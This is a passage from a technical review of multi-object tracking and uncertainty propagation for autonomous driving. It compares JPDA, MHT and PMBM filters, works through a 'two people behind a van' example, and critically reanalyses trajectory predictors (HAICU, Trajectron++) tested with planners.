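Benchmarks have also encouraged the restriction. *Tracking Every Thing in the Wild* (2022) points out that the usual scores group results by predicted class, so a tracker can follow an object perfectly and still lose credit because the label is slightly wrong. The paper proposes scoring classification separately from tracking, and its tracker compares every object with all those in neighbouring frames, whatever their labels.

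*Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of a similar change on BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. The tracker matched detections without regard to class, then gave each track the most frequent label in its history. The table compares this with the same tracker without those two steps.

| Class | Identity switches without the two steps | Reduction with them |
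|---|---|---|
| Rider | 52 | 44.2% |
| Bus | 70 | 35.7% |
| Truck | 219 | 12.3% |
| Car | 6,018 | 1.6% |
| Pedestrian | 2,236 | 1.2% |
| All classes | 8,750 | 2.8% |

The benefit was large for classes that detectors easily confuse with others, such as riders and buses. It was small overall because cars and pedestrians accounted for most identity switches, and label changes evidently caused few of those. A safety engineer might still care more about the result for riders than about the average, although the rider result is based on only 23 fewer switches.

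For trucks, identity switches fell, but two other tracking scores dropped by 1.1 and 1.5 points. The majority rule may have caused the drop. If a detector calls a truck a bus in most frames, the rule changes the correct frames to "bus" as well. Qin and colleagues tested matching and relabeling together, so their results do not show which one lowered the scores. A tracker that kept class probabilities would not need to relabel a whole track.

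Matching without regard to class can also join detections of different objects. For example, BDD100K treats a rider and their bicycle as two objects. Because the two overlap and move together, position alone may not be enough to keep their tracks apart, though their labels usually would be.

A tracker can avoid both problems by using the label as evidence for a match without requiring the classes to agree. Li and Jing include the label's likelihood in the weight of each possible match, and *Joint Target Tracking and Classification with Heterogeneous Sensors* also brings class information into data association. Suppose a detection labeled "pedestrian" could belong to track A, which is 90 percent likely to be a cyclist and otherwise a pedestrian, or to track B, which is 95 percent likely to be a pedestrian and otherwise a cyclist. If the classifier reports "pedestrian" for 30 percent of cyclists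 and 90 percent of pedestrians, the probability of this label is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36 for track A, and
0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.87 for track B.

The label therefore favours track B by 2.4 to one. If the measured position is ten times as likely for track A, the combined evidence favours A by about four to one, and the cyclist's track continues with its history intact. A tracker that required matching classes could not have chosen A. If the position favoured A by only 2.4 to one, the two matches would be equally likely, and the tracker would have good reason to delay choosing.

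## Postponing the choice between explanations

When a tracker can't tell which detection belongs to which object, it can choose the most likely match immediately, average over the possible matches, or keep several of them until later detections help it choose. *Multiple scan data association by convex variational inference (extended version)* (Williams and Lau, 2016) classifies the standard methods by how many scans (rounds of detections) they consider together and by whether they look for the most likely match or compute a probability for each possible match.

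| | Looks for the likeliest match | Computes a probability for each match |
|---|---|---|
| One scan | Nearest-neighbour matching | Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) |
| Several scans | Multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) | Multi-scan versions of JPDA, which need far more computation |

Multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) keeps many possible matches in memory, but it does so to find the single most likely history. That limits how much it can help a planner.

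### Two people behind a van

Suppose a child and an adult walk towards each other along a pavement, and a parked van hides them where they meet. Track A holds the child's history and track B the adult's. A few seconds later, the sensor detects one person at each end of the van, 4 metres apart. Either the two passed each other or both turned back. Each track carries its class belief to the detection it is matched with, so the matching determines where the system places the child.

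The simplest nearest-neighbour matching assigns each track the detection closest to its predicted position, so both tracks can be attached to the same person. Global nearest-neighbour matching avoids this by choosing the best one-to-one match for all the tracks together. Suppose the tracker predicts that the child is 10 centimetres to the right of the van's centre and the adult 10 centimetres to the left. Global matching then assigns the right-hand detection to the child. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 2 metres, that match is only 55 percent likely to be correct.

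The tracker then processes the next scan as if the match were certain. If the match was wrong, later positions won't reveal the mistake, because each person keeps appearing where the wrong track predicts. Only evidence that distinguishes the two people, such as height or walking speed, could reveal it, and the tracker no longer has the alternative match to compare with that evidence.

### Averaging over the matches

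JPDA avoids this commitment by using every plausible detection, weighted by the probability that it belongs to the track. In one dimension, the update that Behera and Kenley (2025) give in *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* is

new estimate = prediction + K × Σ βⱼ × (detectionⱼ − prediction),

where βⱼ is the probability that detection j belongs to the track and K is the Kalman filter's weight for new measurements.

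Averaging the candidates, weighted by probability, works well when they are close together or one is much more likely than the rest. Suppose a track's predicted position is 0, one detection lies at 0.2 metres with probability 0.9, and a stray one lies at 1.5 metres with probability 0.1. With the gain K close to 1, the estimate is about 0.33 metres. If the first detection was correct, the error is only 0.13 metres.

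Behind the van, the two matches are about equally likely. Measured from the van's centre, both predictions are close to 0 and the detections are at −2 and +2 metres, so the update for each track is

0 + K × (½ × (−2) + ½ × 2) = 0.

The tracker now places both the child and the adult at the middle of the van, where the sensor detected nobody. The only uncertainty was about who stood at which end, but averaging has made the tracker wrong about where there are people.

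JPDA increases the estimate's variance when the candidates disagree. If each detection is accurate to 0.5 metres, the variance is 0.5² + 2² = 4.25, a standard deviation of about 2.1 metres. But the usual version describes the result with a single bell curve that peaks at the midpoint. That curve gives a 37 percent probability that the child is within a metre of the van's centre. If the child is equally likely to be at either detection, the correct figure is about 2 percent.

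A tracker can keep both positions instead of merging them. *Marginal multi-Bernoulli filters*, a 2012 analysis of how several tracking methods are related, notes that after two objects have been close together, each track's distribution may have a separate peak for each object. It found that this still caused trouble in its simulations. One reason is that JPDA treats the tracks as independent after each update. If each person has a 50 percent chance of being at each end, independence implies a 25 percent chance that both are on the left, even though the sensor has just detected someone on the right.

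The error can also persist, because if two tracks have identical predictions, JPDA gives them identical updates, and positions alone cannot separate them again. Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues call this merging "track coalescence" (*Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking*, 2023). A variant called set JPDA reduces it by estimating the set of positions without regard to which object is which. In the van example, such an estimate could correctly place one person at each end, but a separate step would have to decide which one is the child.

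### Keeping a tree of alternatives

Multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) postpones the decision. Donald Reid published the first complete algorithm in 1979. It first splits each existing hypothesis into new ones, one for each way of explaining the latest detections. A detection may belong to an existing track, start a new one or be a false alarm, and a track may receive no detection.

The number of hypotheses grows quickly. At ten scans a second, two options per scan give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories after one second. If either person may also go undetected and either detection may be false, two tracks and two detections can be matched in seven ways instead of two, which gives about 282 million histories over the same ten scans. *Scaling Data Association for Hypothesis-Oriented MHT* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) reports that N detections can multiply the number of hypotheses by more than N factorial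 in a single scan, which is more than 3.6 million for ten detections.

Most of these possibilities are implausible, so the tracker first applies gating, which excludes detections too far from a track's prediction. *Autonomous Angles-Only Multitarget Tracking for Spacecraft Swarms* (Kruger and D'Amico, 2020) gives an example with two tracks and four detections, in which gating reduces the number of hypotheses from 21 to 10.

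The tracker then scores each remaining hypothesis by multiplying its previous probability by the likelihood of the new matches, misses and false alarms. Suppose the child was walking faster than the adult before they disappeared, and the person who emerged on the right is now the faster of the two. If each new scan is twice as likely under "they passed each other" as under "they turned back", the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50 percent to 67, 80 and then 89 percent over three scans, or 0.3 seconds.

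Many trackers also score each track by the logarithm of the odds that its detections came from a real object and not from false alarms. A score of 0 means a 50 percent chance that the object is real, and a score of 3 means 95 percent. The score of a whole hypothesis is the sum of its track scores.

Scoring every hypothesis would still take too long in a crowded scene. The tracker can generate only the k best ones with Murty's algorithm, which works as follows:

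1. It converts each possible match into a cost, the negative logarithm of its probability, so that the cheapest complete assignment is also the most probable.
2. It finds the cheapest assignment. Suppose this matches tracks A, B and C to detections 1, 2 and 3.
3. It divides the alternatives into groups. If every track must receive a detection, an alternative either avoids the match A–1 or keeps A–1 and avoids B–2.
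4. It finds the cheapest assignment in each group. The cheaper of the two is the second-best overall.
5. It divides that assignment's group in the same way and continues until it has k assignments.

In the worst case, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses kept, the number of tracks and the square of the number of detections. Motro and Ghosh reduced it by abandoning a calculation as soon as it scored worse than the worst hypothesis still worth keeping, and by skipping pairs that gating had excluded. Their version can consider hundreds or thousands of hypotheses over hundreds of objects in real time. In a simulation that combined several sensors, keeping more hypotheses clearly improved accuracy.

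Clustering saves further work by splitting tracks into groups that have no candidate detections in common. If two groups on opposite sides of a street each have 32 possible histories, the tracker can store 64 histories instead of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations.

### Fixing old choices

Even with these reductions, the tree would grow indefinitely, so the tracker must prune it. It may delete hypotheses below a certain probability or keep only a fixed number. The N-scan rule instead limits how long a choice can remain open. After each scan, the tracker finds the best current hypothesis, traces it back to the choice N scans earlier, and deletes every branch that follows from a different option. With two options per scan and N = 5, at most 2⁵ = 32 histories remain.

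If N = 3 in the van example, the tracker deletes "they turned back" after three scans, when that hypothesis still has an 11 percent probability. No later evidence can restore it. A larger N would keep it longer but require more computation. Pruning by probability also leaves out how much harm would result if a deleted hypothesis were true.

Waiting for more scans helps only if they contain new information. Kruger and D'Amico built an MHT-based tracker for satellites that use cameras to follow one another. When the cameras took a picture every minute instead of every two minutes, the share of correct matches fell from 99.7 to 92.7 percent, because the satellites moved less between pictures and measurement noise hid more of their motion. Similarly, raising the frame rate of a car's sensors while keeping N fixed gives the tracker less time to tell two people apart.

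There are two common ways to organise the tree. Reid's hypothesis-oriented version stores complete explanations of the scene and expands them from one scan to the next. Track-oriented MHT stores a separate tree for each possible object, with a branch for each history of matches. At every scan, it builds complete explanations by combining compatible branches, so that no two tracks use the same detection. This takes less memory because many complete explanations share branches.

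### Testing the methods on close objects

Kropfreiter and colleagues compared these approaches in four simulated scenarios, running each 1,000 times for 300 one-second steps. The sensor missed half of all detections, added an average of ten false ones per scan and measured positions with a standard deviation of 10 metres. In one scenario, two targets approached each other, moved in parallel 10 metres apart for 100 steps, and separated.

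JPDA's tracks moved together while the targets were close, and took about 40 steps to separate properly afterwards. MHT's tracks were further apart than the targets, which is the opposite problem and is called track repulsion. When the targets started close together in another scenario, JPDA created only one track for the pair until they separated, while MHT correctly created two.

Track repulsion occurs because MHT estimates positions from its best match alone. Suppose two people stand half a metre apart and the measurement noise is also half a metre. Sometimes the noise reverses their apparent order, so the left-hand person produces the right-hand detection. The best match still gives the left-hand detection to the left-hand track, which pushes the two estimates apart. Kropfreiter and colleagues derive a formula for this bias in a simple one-scan case. With these numbers, the formula gives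 an average estimated gap of 0.7 metres instead of 0.5. Keeping more hypotheses would not remove the bias, because the tracker would still use only the best one.

They also tested belief propagation, a method that several of them had helped develop. It approximates JPDA's match probabilities by repeatedly passing numerical messages between tracks and detections. Its tracks showed no repulsion and much less merging, partly because it exaggerates the more likely matches, roughly as if it raised each probability to a power above 1 and rescaled the results. A power of 2, for example, turns probabilities of 60 and 40 percent into 69 and 31 percent. A power of 1 would give JPDA, and an infinite power would choose only the best match. The improvement therefore comes partly from overconfidence, which could mislead a planner that relies on the probabilities.

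The researchers measured run times in a scenario where six to nine targets met near one point. They did not time MHT.

| Targets | JPDA, median | JPDA, mean | Belief propagation, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 24 s |
| 7 | 4.5 s | 4.6 s | 25 s |
| 8 | 17 s | 33 s | 28 s |
| 9 | 84 s | 2,953 s | 31 s |

JPDA was much faster with six targets, but its computation grows exponentially when objects are too close for gating to separate them. With nine targets, the mean run time was about ten times the 300 seconds simulated. The mean was far above the median because some runs produced many false tracks, each of which added more possible matches. A car would face this problem in a crowd, where a delay is most dangerous.

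### Does keeping more hypotheses improve accuracy?

Kruger and D'Amico ran a broader comparison of their own tracker, SAMUS, with four general-purpose methods from a MATLAB toolbox. One of the four was a PHD filter, which estimates the expected number of objects in each area. In each of the 900 simulations, one satellite tracked three others for two orbits. In the table, a match is an assignment of a detection to a target.

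| Method | Matches that were correct | Target detections matched | Runs with no wrong match | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 87.8% | 37.0% | 30 ms |
| JPDA | 78.8% | 71.1% | 47.5% | 90 ms |
| MHT | 82.2% | 77.2% | 25.7% | 163 ms |
| PHD filter | 90.0% | 55.3% | 58.3% | 50 ms |
| SAMUS | 99.7% | 95.9% | 90.2% | 18 ms |

The toolbox's multiple-hypothesis tracker got only a slightly higher share of its matches right than nearest-neighbour matching did, and the results varied by more than ten percentage points between runs. The tracker also took over five times as long, matched fewer of the detections and had fewer runs without a mistake. For this task, postponing the choice was not enough to make a general-purpose tracker reliable.

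SAMUS also uses MHT, but it adds detailed rules about how satellites can move relative to one another. For example, a track must keep a fairly consistent speed and generally turn in one direction. These rules eliminate many false hypotheses early, which probably explains why SAMUS was faster and more accurate. Kruger and D'Amico designed it for exactly these orbits, while the other methods were generic, so the comparison favours it. Pedestrians are much less predictable than satellites, and rules this strict could delete the correct hypothesis when someone suddenly turns.

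### Including objects not yet detected

MHT usually relies on separate rules of thumb to decide when a track begins and ends. A later family of methods, Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture (PMBM) filters, includes these decisions in the probability model. Xia, Granström and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Scan Implementation of the Trajectory Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filter*, describe its two parts:

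- The Poisson part represents objects that the sensor has not yet detected. It records how many of them to expect in each place.
- The multi-Bernoulli mixture represents objects that the sensor may have detected. Each has a probability of existing and a distribution over its possible states. The mixture contains one such collection of objects for each hypothesis about which detections belong together.

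The Poisson part matters when someone steps out from behind a van. Suppose the filter starts with an expected 0.02 undetected people in each small patch of ground and 0.002 false detections per patch in each scan. The sensor detects 90 percent of people in plain view but nobody behind the van. Ignoring new arrivals, three scans without a detection reduce the expected number in an open patch to 0.02 × 0.1³ = 0.00002, while the number for a patch behind the van stays at 0.02.

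If a detection now appears in the open patch, the probability that it is a real person is

0.9 × 0.00002 / (0.9 × 0.00002 + 0.002) = 0.9 percent.

If the detection appears where someone has just emerged from behind the van, the same calculation with 0.02 gives 90 percent. A tracker that requires several detections before it confirms any new track would treat both cases alike. These figures are invented, and a real system would have to estimate how often people stand in places hidden from its sensors.

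Giving each track a probability of existence also reduces the number of hypotheses. If five tracks might each be false, a filter that allows only "exists" or "doesn't exist" needs up to 2⁵ = 32 hypotheses to cover every combination. A PMBM filter can represent all 32 combinations in one hypothesis with five probabilities.

Xia and colleagues combined this model with several ideas from track-oriented MHT, including the N-scan rule. Their filter estimates whole trajectories and can correct earlier matches when new detections arrive. If those detections indicate that the child turned back behind the van, the filter can revise the child's past path as well as the present position.

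### Why many trackers still commit every frame

Research on the probabilistic methods continues. Behera and Kenley developed a version of JPDA that avoids some numerical errors, and *ModTrack* (2026) uses a PHD filter to combine views from different sensors. But many practical trackers still keep only the best match in each frame. CORT, for example, finds it with the Hungarian algorithm.

One reason not to postpone the choice is the computing time it takes. The tracker on the drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe runs at about the camera's rate of 30 frames a second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds for each frame. At the speeds Kruger and D'Amico measured, nearest-neighbour matching would barely fit that limit, and their generic MHT would take about five times too long. This reason is weaker than it used to be, because those MATLAB programs were not optimised and Motro and Ghosh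 showed that MHT can run much faster.

Another reason is that most matches are easy. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves only 5 centimetres between frames at 30 frames a second. If the nearest other person is 2 metres away, all three methods will almost always choose the same match. The extra computation matters mainly when objects meet, overlap or disappear from view. Those moments are a small share of all frames, so an average score across a dataset may hardly change even if a tracker handles them much better.

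Keeping alternatives in the tracker also has little benefit for the next stage, prediction. A conventional predictor takes one past path for each object, and its developers usually train and test it on the true paths, as *StreamMOTP* (2024) points out. If a predictor accepts only one history, the tracker's other hypotheses are useful only for choosing that history.

### What the tracker passes on

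A tracker can keep hundreds of hypotheses and still give the planner a single, misleading answer. Suppose "they passed each other" has a probability of 52 percent, so the tracker reports the child on the right. One noisy measurement lowers that probability to 48 percent, and the tracker now reports the child on the left. The probability has barely changed, but the child's reported position has moved 4 metres in a tenth of a second. A predictor that calculates speed from successive positions would get 40 m/s, or about 90 mph.

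Kruger and D'Amico note that an MHT system can become inconsistent in this way when it outputs only the most likely track for each target. It could instead output an average over the hypotheses, but they point out that the average may not correspond to any actual measurements. In the example of the child, the average would again be a position at the middle of the van.

The tracker could also avoid jumps by reporting only choices that the N-scan rule has already fixed. However, with N = 5 and ten scans a second, those reports would be half a second old, and a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 metres in that time. Revising the whole trajectory, as Xia and colleagues' filter can, would remove the impossible speed from the child's path. But the planner would still receive one explanation as if it were certain, then a different one in the next frame.

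A more direct solution is to pass the alternatives to the predictor. *MTP* (2021) produces several sets of tracks, each based on a different way of matching the detections, and makes predictions from all of them. This improved predictions on nuScenes by up to 34.2 percent overall, and by up to about 70 percent in difficult scenes where the tracker had swapped identities or broken tracks into fragments. But better predictions don't necessarily lead to safer driving, and the predictor has to process several versions of the same scene.

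*Whose Track Is It Anyway?* removes the matching step. Its predictor receives the detections along with tables of how closely each one resembles those in other frames, so it can use a doubtful match without treating it as certain. However, *StreamMOTP* notes that such methods no longer produce explicit tracks. This would make it harder for an engineer to find out after a crash which past positions the system had assigned to a pedestrian.

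*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) makes a smaller change to the interface by describing each past position as a bell curve instead of a point, so existing predictors can account for the tracker's uncertainty. During training, it adds simulated tracking errors that persist from frame to frame, as real ones often do. The method should help when a position is slightly wrong or drifts. It is less suited to the two people behind the van, because a single bell curve wide enough to cover both ends is still centred between them.

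A tracker that passes along several hypotheses can still choose the wrong ones. Suppose it has six, which differ in where they place the child and how they explain a stray detection beside the van.

| Position of the child | Probabilities of the separate hypotheses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 22%, 20% | 42% |
| Right | 15%, 15%, 14%, 14% | 58% |

The two most probable hypotheses both place the child on the left, although the child is more likely to be on the right. Passing on only those two would therefore hide the more likely position. The tracker should add the probabilities of hypotheses that are equivalent for the planner and pass on the totals, which are 42 percent left and 58 percent right. The planner can then prepare for a child at either end of the van, and a small change in the evidence will change the totals only slightly.

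## Passing class probabilities to prediction and planning

A tracker can pass on all of its class probabilities for an object, such as "cyclist 0.55, pedestrian 0.40, car 0.05" instead of just "cyclist", along with several possible positions. Experiments suggest that passing on the probabilities can improve forecasts somewhat, but no published test shows that it makes driving safer.

### A predictor that takes every probability

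In 2021, Ivanovic and colleagues built a predictor called HAICU that takes all of an object's class probabilities as input. They adapted Trajectron++, a 2020 neural network that forecasts the paths of road users and assumes each one's class is known. Trajectron++ has separate components for each class, so relabeling a car as a pedestrian sends its history through a different part of the network. In one of their examples, this made the car's forecast spread out sharply, which could suddenly change the motion plan.

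HAICU uses the same components for every class and works as follows:

1. For each tenth of a second over the past two seconds, it joins an object's position, velocity and acceleration to its class probabilities.
2. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, condenses this history into a short list of numbers. A second one does the same for nearby objects.
3. HAICU assigns probabilities to 25 patterns of behaviour that it learned during training.
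4. For each pattern, it predicts a range of velocities at each future step and adds them up to get a distribution over positions.

If the probability of "cyclist" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the top label may change, but HAICU's input changes only slightly and still includes the past positions.

Ivanovic and colleagues edited the class probabilities given to HAICU to check that they affected its forecasts. The forecasts spread out when every class was equally likely, and HAICU predicted walking speeds even for cars when every object was labeled "pedestrian" with certainty. Between such extremes the forecasts changed smoothly, but a confident, incorrect label could still make them badly wrong.

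The class probabilities in Lyft's data were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers released a new dataset from Tokyo called PUP (Perceptual Uncertainty in Prediction). It has 1,637 ten-second scenes, 11 classes, and unsmoothed class probabilities.

These probabilities are surprisingly uncertain. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, from 0 for certainty to 2.40 for an even split among 11 classes. The average entropy for cars was 1.10, the same as an even split among three classes. Yet the classifier's top label was correct 96.8 percent of the time on a separate annotated dataset from the same region. At that accuracy, well-calibrated probabilities would have an average entropy of at most about 0.22, so the classifier was probably underconfident. HAICU can learn to compensate for underconfidence during training, but its forecasts might then be worse with a different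 classifier.

### Where the improvement came from

The main comparison covered three seconds of predicted movement. Average error is the mean distance between the most likely predicted path and the true one. Log loss is lower when the predictor gives the true path a higher probability density, and it can be negative.

| Predictor | Average error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.75 m | 0.04 |
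| Separate output for each class | 0.84 m | 0.18 |
| HAICU, top label only | 0.69 m | −0.23 |
| HAICU, all class probabilities | 0.65 m | −0.35 |

Using all the probabilities reduced log loss by a statistically significant 0.12, which means that the probability density on the true path was about 13 percent higher. However, the version of HAICU that used only the top label already achieved 0.06 of the 0.10 metre improvement over Trajectron++, probably because it shared one network across all classes.

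The results for individual classes are less encouraging.

| Class | Share of objects | Trajectron++ | HAICU, top label only | HAICU, all class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 82% | 0.57 m | 0.55 m | 0.53 m |
| Large vehicle | 12% | 0.88 m | 0.85 m | 0.88 m |
| Pedestrian | 4% | 0.50 m | 0.58 m | 0.62 m |
| Bicycle | 0.8% | 0.61 m | 0.56 m | 0.54 m |
| Motorcycle | 0.3% | 0.52 m | 0.43 m | 0.47 m |

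The overall scores match the class results only if the five classes in the table and "unknown", which makes up 0.1 percent of objects, all count equally. Across the five classes in the table, the version with only the top label has a slightly lower average error (0.59 against 0.61 metres). The overall advantage of using all the probabilities must therefore come from the unknown objects, of which the test set probably contained about 30. Their class probabilities were also close to 0 or 1, so both versions of HAICU received almost the same class input for them, and it is hard to attribute the gain to the extra probabilities. If classes are weighted by how common they are, using all the probabilities reduces the average error by about a centimetre.

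The pedestrian result is the most worrying for safety, because HAICU's error was 24 percent higher than Trajectron++'s. Cars outnumber pedestrians in the data by almost 19 to one, so a shared network may mostly learn how cars move. Trajectron++ avoids this by learning pedestrian motion separately.

The comparison also didn't test the harm from class switching, because Ivanovic and colleagues gave Trajectron++ one fixed class for each object, whichever class was most often its top label.

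### Why separate predictors did worse

The version with a separate output for each class resembles the joint belief over motion and class that radar trackers use. Each output had a motion model suited to its class, and the class probabilities determined its weight. This version did almost as well as HAICU on Lyft's data but was clearly worse in Tokyo, where the class probabilities were more uncertain.

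Ivanovic and colleagues attribute this to how the outputs learned. Suppose the classifier gives a car probabilities of 0.4 for car, 0.3 for large vehicle and 0.3 for pedestrian. If the three outputs start out alike, the pedestrian output gets 30 percent of the training signal from the car's path and learns to predict how cars move. With uncertain labels, every output ends up modelling the same paths, so the combined forecast becomes less varied.

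The joint trackers differ from the mixture in this experiment in two ways, so this result isn't evidence against them. Their engineers usually choose each class's motion model in advance, so uncertain labels can't blend the models together. The trackers also use the measured motion to update the class probabilities, whereas the mixture used the classifier's probabilities unchanged.

A network that receives uncertainty as an input may not reflect it in its output. In their separate work on uncertain positions, Ivanovic and colleagues found that giving a predictor the tracker's uncertainty left the uncertainty of its forecasts unchanged. The usual training method rewards a predictor for concentrating its probability on the recorded path, which encourages overconfidence. To correct this, the researchers had to add a second term to the training objective to penalise forecasts that were much more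 or less certain than the tracker.

### Testing the predictors in a driving simulation

Better forecasts don't necessarily lead to better driving. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) connected HAICU and Trajectron++ to the same planner and tested them in closed loop, where the system's own actions change what it meets next. An open-loop test would have put the car back on its recorded path at every step, so the effects of a bad decision could not build up.

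They trained both predictors on the Tokyo data and tested them on nuPlan, a planning benchmark in which simulated road users react to the car. A third predictor projected every road user forward at their current velocity.

The planner repeatedly chooses a sequence of movements that follows the route smoothly while avoiding other vehicles. For each possible future of each vehicle, it calculates an ellipse that contains the vehicle's centre with a chosen probability. It then enlarges the ellipse to allow for the size of both that vehicle and the one it controls. The centre of the controlled vehicle must stay outside the enlarged ellipse. If the chosen probability is 95 percent and the forecast has a standard deviation of 1 metre in every direction, the ellipse is a circle with a radius of 2.45 metres before enlargement. A less certain forecast gives a larger ellipse, which rules out more of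 the road. The planner never receives the class probabilities, so they can affect it only through the forecasts.

The table gives the results for planning 3 and 8 seconds ahead, with standard errors. Progress is the distance covered relative to an expert driver.

| Measure | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, 3 s | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
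| Progress, 3 s | 0.85 ± 0.09 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.78 ± 0.08 |
| Time to collision, 3 s | 0.89 ± 0.63 s | 1.44 ± 0.57 s | 0.71 ± 0.36 s |
| Overall score, 8 s | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Progress, 8 s | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 0.77 ± 0.07 |
| Time to collision, 8 s | 1.19 ± 0.40 s | 2.52 ± 0.65 s | 1.69 ± 0.75 s |

At 8 seconds, HAICU led Trajectron++ by 0.24 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference. At 3 seconds, the lead of 0.08 was only about 1.3 times the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. HAICU's lead over the constant-velocity predictor was just as uncertain at 8 seconds and even smaller at 3 seconds. These calculations treat the results as independent, and comparing the predictors scenario by scenario might be more precise.

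At 3 seconds, the planner made less progress with HAICU than with Trajectron++. Shah and colleagues explain that Trajectron++ missed some risks, so the planner kept driving where it should have slowed down. The shorter time to collision with Trajectron++ fits this explanation, but the error bars are too wide to confirm it.

The main weakness is that nuPlan supplies no class probabilities, so HAICU's higher scores can't come from using class uncertainty during driving. Training on the Tokyo probabilities may have produced a better network, even for objects whose class is certain. The improvement could also come from sharing one set of network components and one motion model across all classes, although Shah and colleagues describe class uncertainty as the only difference between the predictors. Testing the version of HAICU that gets only top labels, with the same planner, would help separate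 these explanations.

Shah and colleagues attribute the result to better-calibrated forecasts. HAICU did have a lower log loss than Trajectron++ at 8 seconds (1.95 against 3.29). But its calibration error, the typical gap between stated probabilities and how often the events occurred, matched that of Trajectron++ at 8 seconds and was slightly worse at 3. The constant-velocity predictor also weakens this explanation, because it led to better driving than Trajectron++ despite a log loss of 1,720 at 8 seconds.

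### Making the forecasts more or less certain

Shah and colleagues also multiplied the variance of the forecasts by a factor before passing them to the planner. A factor of 4 doubles the radius of each ellipse, and a factor of 1/4 halves it.

| Factor | HAICU score | HAICU progress | Trajectron++ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
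| 1 (unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

They conclude that HAICU's forecasts were too cautious, because reducing the uncertainty let the car make more progress and raised its score. But the best score was only 0.04 above the score with unchanged forecasts, which is less than the standard error of the difference. Enlarging the uncertainty ellipses didn't improve safety either, as time to collision fell from 3.19 seconds with unchanged forecasts to 1.83 seconds with twice the variance.

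Trajectron++'s overall score fell almost steadily as uncertainty increased, much as HAICU's did. Shah and colleagues describe Trajectron++'s response to scaling as erratic, unlike HAICU's, but only some of its measures varied irregularly.

The test suggests that Trajectron++ had a problem beyond excessive uncertainty. Judging by their entropy, its 8-second forecasts covered about six and a half times the area of HAICU's. Dividing the variance by four removes most of that difference, yet the score rose only from 0.56 to 0.58. The forecasts may also have been in the wrong place, which narrowing them would do little to correct. In one illustrated scene, Trajectron++ failed to predict that a vehicle behind the car would turn right, while HAICU predicted the turn with increasing probability.

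### Uncertainty in end-to-end systems

Predictors also ignore uncertainties other than class. Wang and colleagues point out that most treat a detected object as definitely present, even when the detection is uncertain. They also cite work in which giving the predictor the uncertainty of an automatically generated road map improved prediction accuracy by up to 15 percent.

Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, carried uncertainty through an end-to-end system that uses only cameras. The system labels every pixel of an overhead map and estimates how uncertain each label is. It then adds up the probabilities of all the drivable classes to get p, and gives the pixel a safety score of

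S = p × (1 − H) + 0.5 × H,

where H is the entropy of the choice between drivable and not drivable, scaled from 0 to 1. A pixel with p = 0.99 scores 0.95, one with p = 0.9 scores 0.71, and one with p = 0.6 scores 0.50. Each candidate path gets the lowest score of any pixel along it, so a single doubtful patch can make the planner prefer another route.

Ryu and colleagues tested the system on difficult and safety-critical scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. Adding the labeled map without its uncertainty raised the overall score from 59.7 to 66.6 out of 100, and including the uncertainty raised it to 69.2, so the labels contributed more than the uncertainty about them. A version that estimated the uncertainty of road boundaries drawn as lines scored only 59.0, so how a system represents uncertainty seems to matter.

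In the full system, which also encourages the car to follow its lane, using uncertainty raised the score from 67.8 to 69.7, while progress fell from 84.8 to 83.3. This is better evidence that uncertainty itself can help a planner than the nuPlan result is, because the system had the uncertainty available during the test. But the uncertainty was about whether the ground is drivable, not about whether someone is a cyclist or a pedestrian. Other road users didn't react to the car, so the test could not show how a cautious decision would affect traffic.

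### Uncertainty that would change the plan

A planner doesn't need to resolve every uncertainty. If a distant object might be a cyclist or a pedestrian but the car would drive the same way in either case, the planner doesn't need to know which it is yet. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to deciding when a car should consult a large AI model over the network, which takes time.

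Their system, SIGMA, first makes a cautious plan that leaves extra space around uncertain obstacles. It then samples several possible versions of the scene, makes a plan for each, and calculates the expected planning gain, which is the average of

(cost of the cautious plan − cost of the plan for the sampled scene) / cost of the cautious plan.

Suppose the cautious plan has a planning cost of 10 because it makes a detour. If the best plan has a cost of 10 in half of the sampled scenes and 6 in the other half, the expected gain, as a fraction of the cautious plan's cost, is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. The car consults the larger model only if this gain outweighs the cost and delay of doing so and the answer is expected before the car reaches the obstacle.

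In a simulated drive past four unfamiliar objects, SIGMA queried the larger model twice and finished in 22.4 seconds, while a system that queried it at fixed intervals did so four times and took 24.1 seconds. In another test with a moving obstacle, SIGMA finished in 17.3 seconds instead of 23.4 because it queried the larger model when overtaking was possible. With only one unfamiliar object, the fixed-interval system was slightly faster.

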